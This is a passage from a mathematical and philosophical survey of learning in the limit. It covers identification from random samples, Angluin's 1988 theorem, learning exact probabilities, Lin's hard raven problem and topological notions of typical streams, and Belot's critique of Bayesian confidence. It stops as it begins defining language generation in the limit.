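A sample drawn from $L$ never contains a string from outside $L$, so it can disagree with $L$ only because something is missing. Let $p$ be the probability of the rarest string of $L$ among the first $n$ strings. Then after $m$ draws

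$$\Pr[\text{the sample disagrees with } L \text{ through } n] \;\le\; n(1-p)^m$$

Let $d_L(n)$ be the smallest $m$ for which the chance of disagreement is below $2^{-n}$, and let $d(n)$ be the largest value of $d_L(n)$ among the first $n$ languages on the list. After $m$ draws, the learner finds the largest $n$, up to $m$, for which $d(n) \le m$. It then guesses the first language on the list that agrees with the sample through $n$.

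Suppose the target first appears on the list as $L_k$. For every $n \ge k$, the chance that a sample of size $d(n)$ disagrees with $L_k$ through $n$ is below $2^{-n}$. These chances have a finite sum, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma the sample almost surely disagrees for only finitely many $n$. More draws can't undo an agreement, because the sample keeps every string already seen and never gains one outside the target. Each language earlier on the list differs from the target on some string, and once $n$ has passed that string and the sample agrees with the target, the earlier language no longer fits. With probability one, the learner settles on $L_k$.

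Assuming that sentences are independent makes the calculation easy but describes speech poorly, since what people say depends on what was said before. Osherson and his co-authors admitted that children's surroundings don't typically supply independent samples, and Horning suggested that learning only requires the relative frequencies of the strings to converge in the right way. Clark instead assumes that the source is *stationary* and *ergodic*. Stationary means that the probabilities don't change over time, which rules out new words entering the language. Ergodic means that, with probability one, each string's relative frequency in the stream approaches its probability. A source that picks one string at random and repeats it forever is stationary but not ergodic, and no learner could learn a language from it.

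The proof then works with one change. If a string never appeared in a stream, its long-run frequency would be zero instead of its true probability, and under ergodicity such streams have probability zero. But ergodicity guarantees only that every string will eventually appear, not by when. The learner still has to compute $d(n)$, which requires knowing a lot about the particular process that produces its data.

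### Breaking the rule

Like the patient learner, the threshold rule for the initial segments fails on a stream chosen to defeat it. An adversary repeats each number $k$ until $m$ passes $4^k$, when the threshold rises above $k$ and the rule guesses $L_k$. The adversary then shows $k+1$, which brings the guess back to $\mathbb{N}$. The stream is a text for $\mathbb{N}$, but the rule never settles on $\mathbb{N}$. Independent draws with the weights $2^{-i}$ produce such a stream with probability zero.

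The rule also fails on a perfectly random stream if the weights are different. Suppose that under $\mathbb{N}$ the number $i$ has probability proportional to $2^{-(2^i)}$. About 79% of the draws are then 1, about 20% are 2, and a 5 appears less than once in a billion draws. After 1,024 draws, the chance that the rule guesses $\mathbb{N}$ is below one in a million. The largest number seen keeps growing, but only about as fast as $\log_2 \log_2 m$, so it falls further and further behind the threshold. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the rule almost surely guesses $\mathbb{N}$ only finitely often and after that guesses one finite segment after another.

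A lower threshold, such as $\tfrac12 \log_2 \log_2 m$, would work for both sets of weights. But it would fail for some still thinner weights, and the same is true of every threshold that rises slowly enough to work for these two sets.

### Angluin's theorem of 1988

Angluin proved in a 1988 technical report that no cleverer rule avoids this problem. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, state her result for any countable class that fails her tell-tale condition. For every learner, there is a language in the class and a distribution on exactly the strings of that language such that the learner fails to identify the language with probability at least 1/3.

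For the initial segments, one can prove this by adapting Gold's argument, replacing long delays with small probabilities. Let $M$ be a learner that succeeds with probability one on every finite segment, for any choice of weights.

- Put all the weight on 1. Since $M$ must settle on $L_1$, there is a time $m_1$ at which it guesses $L_1$ with probability at least 1/2.
- Now give 2 some weight, but so little that it is unlikely to appear in the first $m_1$ draws. On $\{1,2\}$ with these weights $M$ must settle on $L_2$, so at some later time $m_2$ it guesses $L_2$ with probability at least 3/4.
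- Give 3 so little weight that it is unlikely to appear in the first $m_2$ draws, and continue in this way. At each stage $k$, keep the later weights so small that the chance of any number above $k$ appearing by time $m_k$ is at most $2^{-k}$.

The result is a distribution on all of $\mathbb{N}$. At time $m_k$, the chance that $M$ guesses anything other than $L_k$ is at most $2^{-k} + 2^{-k}$. These chances have a finite sum, so almost surely $M$ guesses $L_k$ at time $m_k$ for all but finitely many $k$, and it never settles on $\mathbb{N}$. If $M$ is a program, another program can compute the weights, so assuming that the source is computable doesn't help.

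Conversely, a learner that succeeds on every text also succeeds with probability one on random draws from any distribution, because such draws almost surely form a text. So if the learner must succeed under every distribution, exactly the same classes are identifiable from random draws as under Gold's criterion. Requiring only a success probability above 1/2 does not add any identifiable classes. Kapur and Bilardi show in *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input* that if a learner can identify a class with that probability under every distribution, then some learner can identify it from all texts.

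Assuming that the data aren't chosen in response to the learner's guesses doesn't by itself make more classes learnable. Whenever an adversary can prevent a class from being learned, some distribution fixed independently of those guesses can too. The probabilistic view therefore loses much of its intuitive appeal, which rests on the idea that learning should be easier without an adversary.

Random sampling does help a learner that must also be differentially private. *Differential privacy* requires that changing a single item of the data change the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this requirement to the learner's whole sequence of guesses. They prove that no private learner can identify, from every text, the class of two languages made up of the even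 numbers and all the positive integers. An ordinary learner can guess the even numbers until it reads an odd one, then switch permanently to all the positive integers, but a private learner can't depend so heavily on one item. When the data are drawn independently and the target is all the positive integers, odd numbers keep arriving at a steady rate and the evidence builds up. Private learners can identify every class that meets Angluin's condition from such data, whatever the distribution.

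### What the learner has to know

The gain in Horning's and Clark's results comes from the learner's knowledge of the distributions. In Clark's set-up, each language has one distribution, which the learner can compute. Clark calls his assumptions mild. Requiring a distribution to be computable is mild, but requiring the learner to know which distribution goes with which language is much stronger, since two families may speak the same English but talk about entirely different things, and so produce different distributions.

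The proof uses the distribution only to find $p$, however, the probability of the rarest relevant string. Any positive number below $p$ would also work, but the learner would have to wait longer. The learner in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) relies on this weaker kind of knowledge, a computable lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. For the initial segments, the learner wouldn't need the actual weights if it knew that under $\mathbb{N}$ every number $i$ has a probability of at least $2^{-i}/1000$, say.

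Variations of their method use other information, such as an order in which the strings become steadily rarer. A string that has appeared many times then gives a lower bound on the probability of every string earlier in the order, so the absence of those strings becomes informative. This wouldn't help with the initial segments, because it gives no lower bound for numbers above the largest one seen, and the argument against $M$ can also use steadily decreasing weights.

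### How quickly the chance of error falls

Measure-one identification says nothing about how large a sample the learner needs. Kalavasis and colleagues ask how fast the chance of a wrong guess falls as the sample size $n$ grows. A learner has *rate* $R(n)$ if for every distribution on a language in the class there are constants $C$ and $c$ with

$$\Pr[\text{wrong guess after } n \text{ draws}] \;\le\; C \cdot R(c\,n) \quad\text{for all } n$$

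Kalavasis and colleagues prove that any countable class in which at least two languages overlap can be identified either at a nearly exponential rate or at no rate at all. If the class meets Angluin's condition, then for any $g$ that grows more slowly than $n$, some learner achieves the rate $e^{-g(n)}$, and no learner does better than $e^{-n}$. If the class fails the condition, no rate is achievable, because for every learner there is some distribution under which the chance of a wrong guess doesn't tend to zero.

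The limit on speed comes from unlucky samples. Suppose two languages share a string $x$ that has probability 1/2 under each. Then with probability $2^{-n}$ the sample consists of $n$ copies of $x$, and no guess can be right for both languages. For at least one of them, the guess on such samples is wrong for infinitely many $n$.

One can achieve nearly this speed by starting from a learner that succeeds on every text. On random draws, this learner eventually stops making mistakes, so for some number $t^*$, it has stopped after $t^*$ items with probability at least 6/7. One can divide a large sample into batches of $t^*$ items, run a fresh copy of the learner on each, and adopt a guess on which at least 5/7 of the copies agree. The chance that fewer than 5/7 of them are right falls exponentially with the number of batches. Since $t^*$ depends on the unknown distribution, the actual method uses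 batches whose length grows very slowly with $n$ and eventually passes $t^*$. This growth makes the rate almost exponential instead of exactly exponential.

An exponential rate may still require arbitrarily many samples, because its constants may depend on the distribution. Suppose the class contains only $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$, and 2 has probability $q$ when the target is $\{1,2\}$. For that target, a learner that guesses $\{1\}$ until it sees a 2 is wrong after $n$ draws with probability $(1-q)^n$, which decays exponentially for every $q$. After 1,000 draws, the chance of error is 37% if $q$ is one in a thousand and 99.9% if $q$ is one in a million. No sample size is enough for all values of $q$. PAC learning avoids this problem because it tolerates errors on rare examples, whereas identification requires the exact language.

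### Learning the probabilities themselves

If the gain comes from knowing the distribution, we might hope that the learner can also infer the distribution from the data. The simplest case is a coin of unknown bias $p$. The observed frequency of heads converges to $p$, but to identify $p$ the learner must, from some toss onward, always name it exactly.

A program can learn a coin's exact bias with probability one if the bias is a fraction. It lists the fractions as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on, and after $m$ tosses it guesses the first one within $m^{-1/4}$ of the observed frequency. The chance that the true bias lies outside this margin is at most $2e^{-2\sqrt m}$. These bounds have a finite sum over $m$, so with probability one this happens only finitely often, and the shrinking margin eventually excludes every earlier fraction. For a coin with bias 1/3, the closest earlier fraction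 is 1/2, which is 1/6 away, so the guess is usually wrong until about the 1,296th toss and usually right after that.

Paul Vitányi and Nick Chater claimed in a 2013 preprint that some program could do the same for every *computable* bias, one whose digits a program can print. In *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014), Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues proved that no program can. They also proved that every program has less than a 1% chance of success on some computable bias, and that it doesn't help to let the program keep switching between explanations that fit the data about equally well.

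The proof relies on the fact that a program can name at most $2^K$ biases after $K$ tosses. Some other computable bias differs from all of these but is so close to the true one that $K$ tosses will hardly ever distinguish them. On a coin with that other bias, the program's guess at toss $K$ is wrong. Repeating this step with ever closer biases forces the program to make errors later and later in the stream.

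Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, accept that their earlier claims were too broad and prove a narrower theorem. A program can identify the distribution of independent draws with probability one if the distribution belongs to a known collection and some program can list either the collection's members or everything outside it. The fractions qualify, and so do all stochastic grammars with fractional probabilities. The computable biases don't qualify, because a program that lists them all will also list some programs that never finish. The same problem arises with computable texts in Gold's setting.

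When the draws depend on one another, the learner's target becomes unclear. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a machine that tosses a coin once and then either prints zeros forever or imitates a second machine. Any plausible output of the second machine is also a plausible output of the first, so the learner can't tell from the data which of the two it faces. Both teams therefore require the learner to find only some distribution under which the stream is *typical*, meaning it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out.

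The two papers are compatible on this goal. Vitányi and Chater show that, when the candidate distributions come from a suitable collection, a program can settle on one for which the stream is typical. This holds for every typical stream, without even a probability-zero set of exceptions. Bienvenu and colleagues find that a program can achieve only a weaker kind of success for all computable distributions at once. From some point on, the stream is typical for every distribution the program guesses, but the program may keep changing its guess forever, and the fit may get worse without limit. Bienvenu and colleagues had first conjectured that even this was impossible.

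### Children and missing corrections

These theorems also bear on the argument that children, who rarely hear useful corrections, must be born with knowledge of grammar. According to the psychologist Steven Pinker, children who adopt too broad a rule "will have no way of knowing that they are wrong" unless someone corrects them. The linguist Bart Geurts parodied the argument by applying it to animals. Most people know there are no three-legged animals, although nobody has observed their absence and few have been told about it. It would be silly to conclude that this knowledge is innate.

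Vitányi and Chater point out that some limits on what speakers can say could hardly be innate. English speakers say "I like singing", "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing", but they reject "I enjoy to sing". No general principle of grammar explains the difference, so children must learn it from what they hear. If the sentences are independent draws from a stochastic grammar with fractional probabilities, Vitányi and Chater's theorem supplies a program that will almost surely learn such exceptions without correction. The theorem refutes the claim that learning from positive examples alone is impossible in principle.

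The case for success with probability one is less effective against a more careful claim about the need for prior assumptions. In 1997 Lila Gleitman and two other linguists wrote that no procedure, "statistical or other", could learn even simple classes of languages without substantial prior assumptions. Angluin's 1988 theorem supports them on this point, because a statistical learner with no prior assumptions about the distribution can identify only the classes that Gold's criterion already allowed. Clark replies that Gold's result depends on an excessively strict definition, which requires success on all texts, but the successful learners all rely on assumptions about how often strings occur.

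Such assumptions need not amount to innate *knowledge*. The philosopher Robert Matthews argued that a learner could exploit a restriction on its data only if it knew about it. Clark finds this absurd, since every learning program has limits that are not represented in it. The threshold rule supports his view. It compares the largest number seen with $\tfrac12 \log_2 m$ and contains no statement about probabilities, so it works on some sources and fails on others without representing the difference. Children could likewise have habits of generalising that happen to suit human speech. Clark grants that infants must have some such bias, because any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars.

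His more serious complaint is that children have to learn from a finite amount of speech, a case that none of these theorems covers. In the example of the initial segments, the threshold rule could recognise no segment beyond $L_{11}$ from the 4,280,000 sentences that Morgan estimated for a child. A sharper rule could do only a little better. With the weights $2^{-i}$, more than 99% of samples of that size from $\mathbb{N}$ contain no number above 30, so no learner could reliably tell $\mathbb{N}$ from $L_{30}$.

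## The case for success on all but a negligible set of streams

Measure-one identification makes more classes learnable only if the learner knows something about how often each string occurs. A third approach also allows failure on a small set of streams, but it defines smallness by how streams branch apart as the data come in, without using probabilities. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, uses it to defend the inference from seeing many ravens, all of them black, to the conclusion that all ravens are black. Gold's criterion can't support this inference if a white raven might exist but never be observed, because then no learner succeeds in every possible case.

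### The hard raven problem

The hard raven problem drops the assumption that any non-black raven would eventually turn up, and keeps only the assumption that ravens don't change colour. The inquirer writes B for a black raven, W for a raven of any other colour and O for an object that isn't a raven. A *state* is a stream of these letters paired with the true answer. There are three kinds of state:

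- The answer is Yes, and the stream contains only Bs and Os.
- The answer is No, and the stream contains at least one W.
- The answer is No, but the stream contains only Bs and Os, because the inquirer never meets a non-black raven.

Lin calls the last kind *Cartesian*, after Descartes's deceiving demon, who here always hides a white raven behind the inquirer's back. Every Cartesian state has a *normal* counterpart with the same stream, in which all ravens are black. A learner sees the same items in both states, so it gives the same answers and can't end up right in both.

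Assigning probabilities doesn't settle the question either. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, an assignment of probabilities to the possibilities, and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose a Bayesian gives 8% to the normal state with the stream BBB… and 2% to its Cartesian counterpart, and spreads the rest over states in which a W eventually appears. As black ravens accumulate, they rule out more of the other states, and the probability of Yes rises towards 80%. If the two figures were swapped, it would approach 20%. No evidence can change the ratio between the two states, so the prior alone determines the conclusion.

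Requiring convergence with probability one by the Bayesian's own prior doesn't help. A prior that gives the normal state probability zero and the Cartesian state some positive probability meets that requirement, but a Bayesian with that prior concludes from black ravens that some raven isn't black. Lin also doesn't assume objective chances, because the statement that certain ravens are black doesn't imply that there are any such chances. He looks instead for the highest standard of success that some learner can meet without them.

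### Nowhere dense sets

Two streams are close if they agree for a long time before they differ, since the inquirer then needs many observations to tell them apart. Let $|h|$ be the set of states in which hypothesis $h$ is true, and let $|\sigma|$ be the set of states whose streams begin with the finite sequence $\sigma$. A set of states $A$ is *nowhere dense* in $|h|$ if every beginning that is possible under $h$ has a continuation that is possible under $h$ and excludes $A$:

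$$\text{for every } \sigma \text{ with } |h| \cap |\sigma| \neq \varnothing, \text{ some } \tau \text{ extending } \sigma \text{ has } |h| \cap |\tau| \neq \varnothing \text{ and } A \cap |h| \cap |\tau| = \varnothing$$

In other words, whatever the inquirer has seen so far, some further finite evidence would rule out every state in $A$ in which $h$ is true. Similarly, a straight line is nowhere dense in a plane because every disc contains a smaller disc that misses the line.

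A learner converges to the truth *almost everywhere* if, for each hypothesis, its failures form a nowhere dense set among the states in which that hypothesis is true. Any lenient criterion needs a way to exclude trivial learners, and this one does so by treating each hypothesis separately. A learner that always answers No doesn't meet the criterion, because it fails in every Yes state and the set of all Yes states is not nowhere dense in itself.

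The Cartesian states are nowhere dense among the No states. No Cartesian state begins with a finite sequence of observations that contains a W. Any finite sequence without a W can be extended by adding one, and the longer sequence is possible if the answer is No.

The bold learner from the easy problem answers Yes until a W appears and No from then on. It converges to the right answer in every state except the Cartesian No states. It therefore converges almost everywhere, although no learner converges everywhere.

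### Ruling out the opposite inference

Some absurd learners also converge almost everywhere. One of Lin's examples is a *counterinductive* learner. As long as it has seen only black ravens, even a million of them, it answers No, concluding that some raven isn't black. Once it has seen anything else, it follows the bold rule.

This learner is wrong in the normal state with the stream BBB… and right in its Cartesian counterpart. Otherwise it succeeds and fails in the same states as the bold learner. A single Yes state is nowhere dense, because an O could follow any run of Bs, so the extra failure doesn't count. (The example depends on the Os. If every observation were of a raven, BBB… would be the only Yes state, and a learner that failed in it would fail in all of them.)

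Lin adds two requirements. The first is that a learner converge on a *maximal domain*, which means that no other learner succeeds in all the same states and in some more. The counterinductive learner meets this requirement, because it is right in one state of every indistinguishable pair and in every state with a W. But it fails the second requirement, stability, which forbids a learner to abandon a true answer. If its first observations are B and O, it answers No and then Yes. If the next observation is W, then No was true all along and the learner abandoned it.

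Stability rules out every other counterinductive learner by the same argument as in the easy problem. If a learner answers No before seeing a W and later switches to Yes, still without seeing one, it may have abandoned the truth, since a W could come next and make No correct. A learner that answers No in this way and converges almost everywhere must make this switch on some stream. Its failures are nowhere dense among the Yes states, so any sequence without a W has a continuation, also without a W, such that the learner succeeds in every Yes state compatible with that continuation. In those states it must eventually answer Yes.

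A learner that is stable and converges almost everywhere therefore never answers No before it has seen a W. Such a learner may still be too cautious. For example, a learner that withholds judgement as long as it has seen only black ravens, and otherwise follows the bold rule, is stable. The only state where it fails and the bold learner succeeds is the normal state with the stream BBB…, so it also converges almost everywhere. But its domain isn't maximal, because the bold learner succeeds in that state and wherever the cautious learner does.

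This argument generalizes. A learner that never answers No without a W fails in every Cartesian state, so it succeeds only in states where the bold learner does. If its domain is maximal, it succeeds in all the states where the bold learner does. These include every Yes state, so it must settle on Yes on every stream without a W.

### The Hard Raven and Ockham Stability theorems

Lin compares nine standards, each pairing one of three requirements on where a learner succeeds with one of three on how it succeeds. The strictest requirement on how it succeeds is *perfect monotonicity*, which allows a learner to withhold judgement but never to give a wrong answer or abandon a right one. In the hard raven problem, no evidence excludes a hidden white raven, so such a learner could never answer Yes and would fail in every Yes state.

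| | Everywhere | Almost everywhere, on a maximal domain | Almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly monotonic | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Stable | Impossible | Achievable | Achievable |
| No further requirement | Impossible | Achievable | Achievable |

The Hard Raven Theorem states that exactly these four standards are achievable, and that a learner can meet the strongest only by making the ordinary inference to "all ravens are black". The argument for induction also needs the premise that the best learners meet the highest achievable standard. This premise is a value judgement, and someone who doesn't care about stability has no reason to accept the conclusion.

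Lin proves a similar theorem for Bayesians. One prior that meets the strongest standard gives Yes and No a probability of 1/2 each. Under Yes, each observation is equally likely to be B or O, and under No it is equally likely to be B, O or W. After $n$ observations without a W, the probability of Yes is $1/(1+(2/3)^n)$, which is about 98% when $n$ is 10. This prior gives the Cartesian states a combined probability of zero. The theorem provides a reason to choose such a prior, which the rules of probability alone do not provide.

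The Ockham Stability Theorem extends the argument to other questions. One hypothesis is *simpler* than another if it is compatible with strictly fewer finite sequences of data. In the raven problem, Yes is simpler than No because a W refutes Yes and nothing refutes No. Under Lin's version of Ockham's razor, a learner accepts a hypothesis only if no simpler one fits the data, and then keeps it until the data refute it. He proves that a learner that converges almost everywhere is stable if and only if it follows this rule.

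For example, suppose the inquirer asks how many non-black ravens will ever turn up, and assumes the number is finite. "One" is simpler than "two" because any sequence with at most one non-black raven could also be the beginning of a stream with two. A learner that follows the razor answers with the number seen so far. A learner that has seen one non-black raven and jumps ahead to "two" must change its answer to "one" if it goes long enough without seeing another. If a second and last non-black raven then arrives, the learner has given up a correct answer.

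Lin applied a very similar argument to causal inference in 2019, using a theorem he had proved with Jiji Zhang. Researchers who infer causes from observational data usually assume *faithfulness*, which rules out causal effects that exactly cancel. A drug might raise blood pressure through one mechanism and lower it by the same amount through another, so the data look as if the drug had no effect. Such a case resembles a Cartesian state, and Lin and Zhang studied how to learn causal structure without assuming that such cases never occur.

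### When the question is harder

An inquirer may not ignore a set of states just because it is nowhere dense. In the raven problem, as Lin points out, each state by itself forms a nowhere dense set, so an inquirer who ignored all nowhere dense sets would ignore every state. Lin uses the notion only to compare learners. The Cartesian states remain possible, and the bold learner is wrong in all of them.

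The account also gives no guidance on some questions that are only slightly harder. In what Lin calls the very hard raven problem, the inquirer also asks whether a non-black raven will ever be observed. The possible answers are that all ravens are black, that some are not but every observed raven will be, and that a non-black raven will be observed. The second answer now gives the Cartesian states their own hypothesis, and no learner converges almost everywhere.

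Suppose a learner did. Then there would be some finite sequence of Bs and Os such that the learner succeeds in every state that begins with it and in which all ravens are black. That sequence could be extended, again without a W, so that the learner also succeeds in every Cartesian state that begins with the longer sequence. But any stream of Bs and Os that begins with the longer sequence belongs to one state of each kind, and the learner can't be right in both.

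The Cartesian states are therefore negligible only when the question groups them with states in which a W appears. Lin accepts that his advice depends on the question. He thinks the harder question raises a general doubt about the external world, which needs a separate reply. But the ravens and the possible observations are the same in both problems, and a sceptic can avoid his conclusion by asking for more detail.

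Lin's later paper *A General Theory of (Identification in the) Limit and Convergence* proposes a second definition of identification for problems in which even the entire infinite stream need not determine the correct answer. Neither his definition nor Gold's implies the other, and he recommends that a learner meet both where possible.

### Typical streams and fair coins

A set of streams can be nowhere dense even if its probability is close to 1, because being nowhere dense depends on which continuations are possible, however improbable they are. For example, if a stream of fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, is divided into consecutive blocks of length 10, 11, 12 and so on, the chance that at least one block consists entirely of 1s is at most $2^{-10} + 2^{-11} + \cdots = 2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%. The set of streams with no such block therefore has a probability of at least 99.8%. But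 it is nowhere dense among all binary streams, because after any beginning, the next full block could consist entirely of 1s.

Topologists usually use a broader notion of smallness. A set is *meagre* if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and *co-meagre* if its complement is meagre. Mathematicians often call the members of a co-meagre set typical. By a theorem of René-Louis Baire, no set of binary streams is both meagre and co-meagre, so the distinction is not trivial.

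Meagre sets behave like sets of probability zero in some ways. For instance, a union of countably many meagre sets is also meagre. But a meagre set can have probability one. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) explains this with a standard example. By the strong law of large numbers, the share of 1s in a stream of fair coin tosses approaches 1/2 with probability one, yet the streams for which this happens form a meagre set.

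Let $A_n$ be the set of streams in which the share of 1s stays below 3/4 from the $n$-th item on. Any finite beginning can be extended with enough 1s to push the share above 3/4 after item $n$, so $A_n$ is nowhere dense. Every stream whose share of 1s approaches 1/2 belongs to some $A_n$, so all such streams lie in the union of $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$, which is meagre.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) uses the Banach-Mazur game to explain why a meagre set should count as small. Two players build an infinite binary stream by taking turns appending a finite string of any length. The first player wins if the finished stream belongs to a chosen set $S$; otherwise the second wins. The second player has a winning strategy exactly when $S$ is meagre.

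Suppose $S$ contains the streams in which the share of 1s approaches 1/2. The second player can always append a run nine times as long as everything so far, using 1s on one turn and 0s on the next. If the first player opens with ten 0s, the second adds ninety 1s, so that 90% of the items are 1s. If the first player then adds a hundred more items, the second adds 1,800 0s, and the share of 1s falls below 10%. The share keeps swinging this way forever, whatever the first player does.

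Since the second player can force these swings, they occur in topologically typical streams. A fair coin produces such a stream with probability zero. Topologically typical streams therefore look as if an opponent had intervened repeatedly, for longer each time.

### The return of Gold's adversary

Ignoring meagre sets of texts does not remove Gold's adversary for the class that contains the sets $L_n = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and the set $\mathbb{N}$ of all positive integers. If a learner $M$ identifies each $L_n$ on typical texts for $L_n$, then $M$ fails on typical texts for $\mathbb{N}$.

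Any finite beginning of a text for $\mathbb{N}$, with largest number $m$, could also begin a text for $L_m$. Some typical texts for $L_m$ start this way, so the beginning has a continuation after which $M$ guesses $L_m$. The stream can then move on to larger numbers and still be a text for $\mathbb{N}$. For each $k$, the texts on which $M$ guesses $\mathbb{N}$ at every step from $k$ on are therefore nowhere dense among the texts for $\mathbb{N}$. The texts on which $M$ settles on $\mathbb{N}$ form a countable union of these sets, so they are meagre.

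The proof is essentially Gold's, but here the learner fails on almost all texts for $\mathbb{N}$ in the topological sense, rather than just one. The threshold rule for the probabilities $2^{-i}$ also fails in this sense, even though it succeeds with probability one, because typical texts for $\mathbb{N}$ contain pauses long enough to make it guess wrong infinitely often.

The topological approach helps in the hard raven problem because a single white raven would permanently end a Cartesian deception. In Gold's class, the evidence for $\mathbb{N}$ is never final, since another long pause can always follow.

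### Predicting the next bit

Belot proves that prediction is just as hard when all binary streams are admissible. A predictor reads the stream one bit at a time and guesses the next bit. On the strict criterion, it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. Each predictor succeeds on only countably many of the uncountably many streams. After its last mistake, the stream matches its predictions, so the predictor and the bits up to that mistake determine the whole stream, and there are only countably many such finite beginnings.

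A more lenient criterion allows infinitely many mistakes, provided that their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. A predictor that always guesses 1 then succeeds on uncountably many streams, including every stream with arbitrary bits in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1s everywhere else. But the set of streams on which any given predictor succeeds is still meagre. Any beginning of length $\ell$ can be extended by $\ell$ bits that the predictor guesses wrong, after which at least half of its guesses have been mistakes. On a typical stream this happens infinitely often. The supplier therefore has to contradict the predictor only in occasional long bursts, rather than at every step as Putnam's did.

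No predictor is best either. For any predictor, one that always guesses the opposite succeeds on a completely different set of streams. Given any countable list of further streams, another predictor succeeds on all of them and on every stream the original could predict. Belot proves similar results for computable predictors on computable streams, using a computational version of meagreness. They also hold for forecasters who try to learn the probability of each next bit.

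A fair coin is equally discouraging, since with probability one any predictor is right about half the time. Belot's results need no assumption about chances. They concern learners that must handle all binary streams, or all computable ones, so they don't rule out success for learners that face a narrower range of streams.

### Are Bayesians overconfident?

Belot's 2013 paper "Bayesian Orgulity" (orgulity is an old word for pride) used the conflict between topology and probability to criticise Bayesians. A theorem of Paul Lévy implies that, for any question the whole stream settles, a Bayesian must be certain that the probability they give to the true answer will approach 1. Belot objected that Bayesians must be certain of this even when they would fail on topologically typical streams.

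Suppose that a Bayesian wants to know whether a binary stream eventually consists only of 0s. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* about this question if, after any finite beginning, some continuation would raise the probability that it does to at least 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2. In the Banach-Mazur game, the second player can alternate between the two kinds of continuation. The probability then keeps crossing 1/2 and approaches neither 0 nor 1, so the Bayesian fails on a co-meagre set of streams.

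One open-minded prior gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin supplying the whole stream. Otherwise, the coin supplies only the first $T$ items and the rest are 0s, where $T$ is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. After $n$ items ending in a 1, a run of $n+10$ further 0s raises the probability of Yes above 99%. A single 1 then lowers it below 0.02%. If the stream repeats this pattern forever, the correct answer is No, but a Bayesian with this prior keeps returning to near certainty that it is Yes. The Bayesian initially gave such streams a combined probability of zero.

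Belot concluded that Bayesianism "renders a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". The probability of zero is only the Bayesian's own opinion, whereas a co-meagre set is large whatever anyone believes. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already answered a related worry in 1984, arguing that it makes no sense to ask Bayesians why they dismiss a set of probability zero, since the probabilities are their own degrees of belief. This explains why Bayesians can't share Belot's worry, but it doesn't assure an outsider that Bayesians will succeed.

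Zaffora Blando asks which questions give rise to the conflict. She considers Bayesians whose priors have *full support*, meaning that they give every finite beginning of a stream a positive probability. If finitely many observations always settle the question, such a Bayesian reaches the truth on every stream. If finite data can verify one of the answers, or if some learner can decide the question in the limit, the Bayesian succeeds on a co-meagre set of streams. The easy raven problem falls in this second group, because one white raven settles the question.

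Her proof relies on another theorem of Baire's. A question defines a function that assigns 1 to streams on which the answer is Yes and 0 to the others. The function is *continuous* at a stream if some finite beginning of that stream fixes the answer. A Bayesian with full support reaches the truth at every stream where the function is continuous. For the questions just described, Baire's theorem implies that the function is continuous at all streams outside a meagre set.

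The conflict returns for harder questions. A Bayesian who is certain that the data come from a fair coin is also certain that the share of 1s will approach 1/2, and no finite evidence changes this opinion. The opinion is correct only on a meagre set of streams. Zaffora Blando uses the related example of whether a stream passes certain computable tests of randomness. She proves that at every higher level of a standard scale of complexity, a Bayesian with a computable prior with full support succeeds on only a meagre set of streams for some question.

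She also identifies particular streams on which learning succeeds, which a result about size alone doesn't do. A stream is *1-generic* if, for every list of finite strings that a program can produce, either some beginning of the stream is on the list or some beginning has no extension on the list. These streams form a co-meagre set. On each of them, every Bayesian with full support learns the answer to every question that is at the level where success is typical and has a suitable computable description.

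Zaffora Blando leaves open whether topology is relevant to rational belief. The philosopher Simon Huttegger argued in 2015 that it isn't, because topology concerns closeness and limits while probability concerns degrees of belief, and nothing requires the two to agree. The example of the long runs supports him to some extent. They appear in typical streams only because they can always occur, and someone with good evidence that a coin is fair needn't expect them. But an inquirer without such evidence who calls them improbable is making an added assumption about the source.

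Huttegger (2015) proposed treating two hypotheses as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero, which removes distinctions that would take infinitely many observations to make. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, makes finer distinctions instead. He uses a rigorous theory of infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to model $\nu$ tosses of a coin, where $\nu$ is larger than any ordinary whole number. If the coin is fair, the hypothesis that the last toss lands heads has probability 1/2 until that toss, so a Bayesian can expect to get no closer to the truth about it after any ordinary number of tosses.

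Huttegger proves that Bayesians in this setting expect to approach the truth if and only if, by their own probabilities, the tosses numbered beyond every ordinary number would add almost nothing to what they already know. They can therefore be modest about some questions and confident about others without giving up the usual rules of probability. He says that he is not answering Belot's topological argument. Under his theory, Bayesians no longer have to be confident, but they can still be confident of success on a question where typical streams lead to failure.

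## The case for keeping every stream and asking less of the learner

Researchers in Gold's tradition, probabilists and topologists all require the learner to find the right answer, but they differ over which streams it may fail on. An alternative is to require success on every text and give the learner an easier task.

For each whole number $i \ge 0$, let $R_i$ be the set of integers from $-i$ upwards, and take the class that contains every $R_i$ together with the set $\mathbb{Z}$ of all integers. Each $R_i$ is contained in the next, and their union is $\mathbb{Z}$, so by Gold's argument no learner can identify the class from text. But a learner that only has to name a new member of the target can always name the number one above the largest it has seen. Every set in the class continues upwards without a gap, so this answer is correct from the first step, even if the learner never works out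 where the target begins. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, use a class of this kind to introduce the task.

### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, defined the task with large language models in mind. A learner $G$ reads a text and outputs one string after each item. It *generates* a class $C$ *in the limit* if, from some time on, every output is a string of the target that the text has not yet shown:

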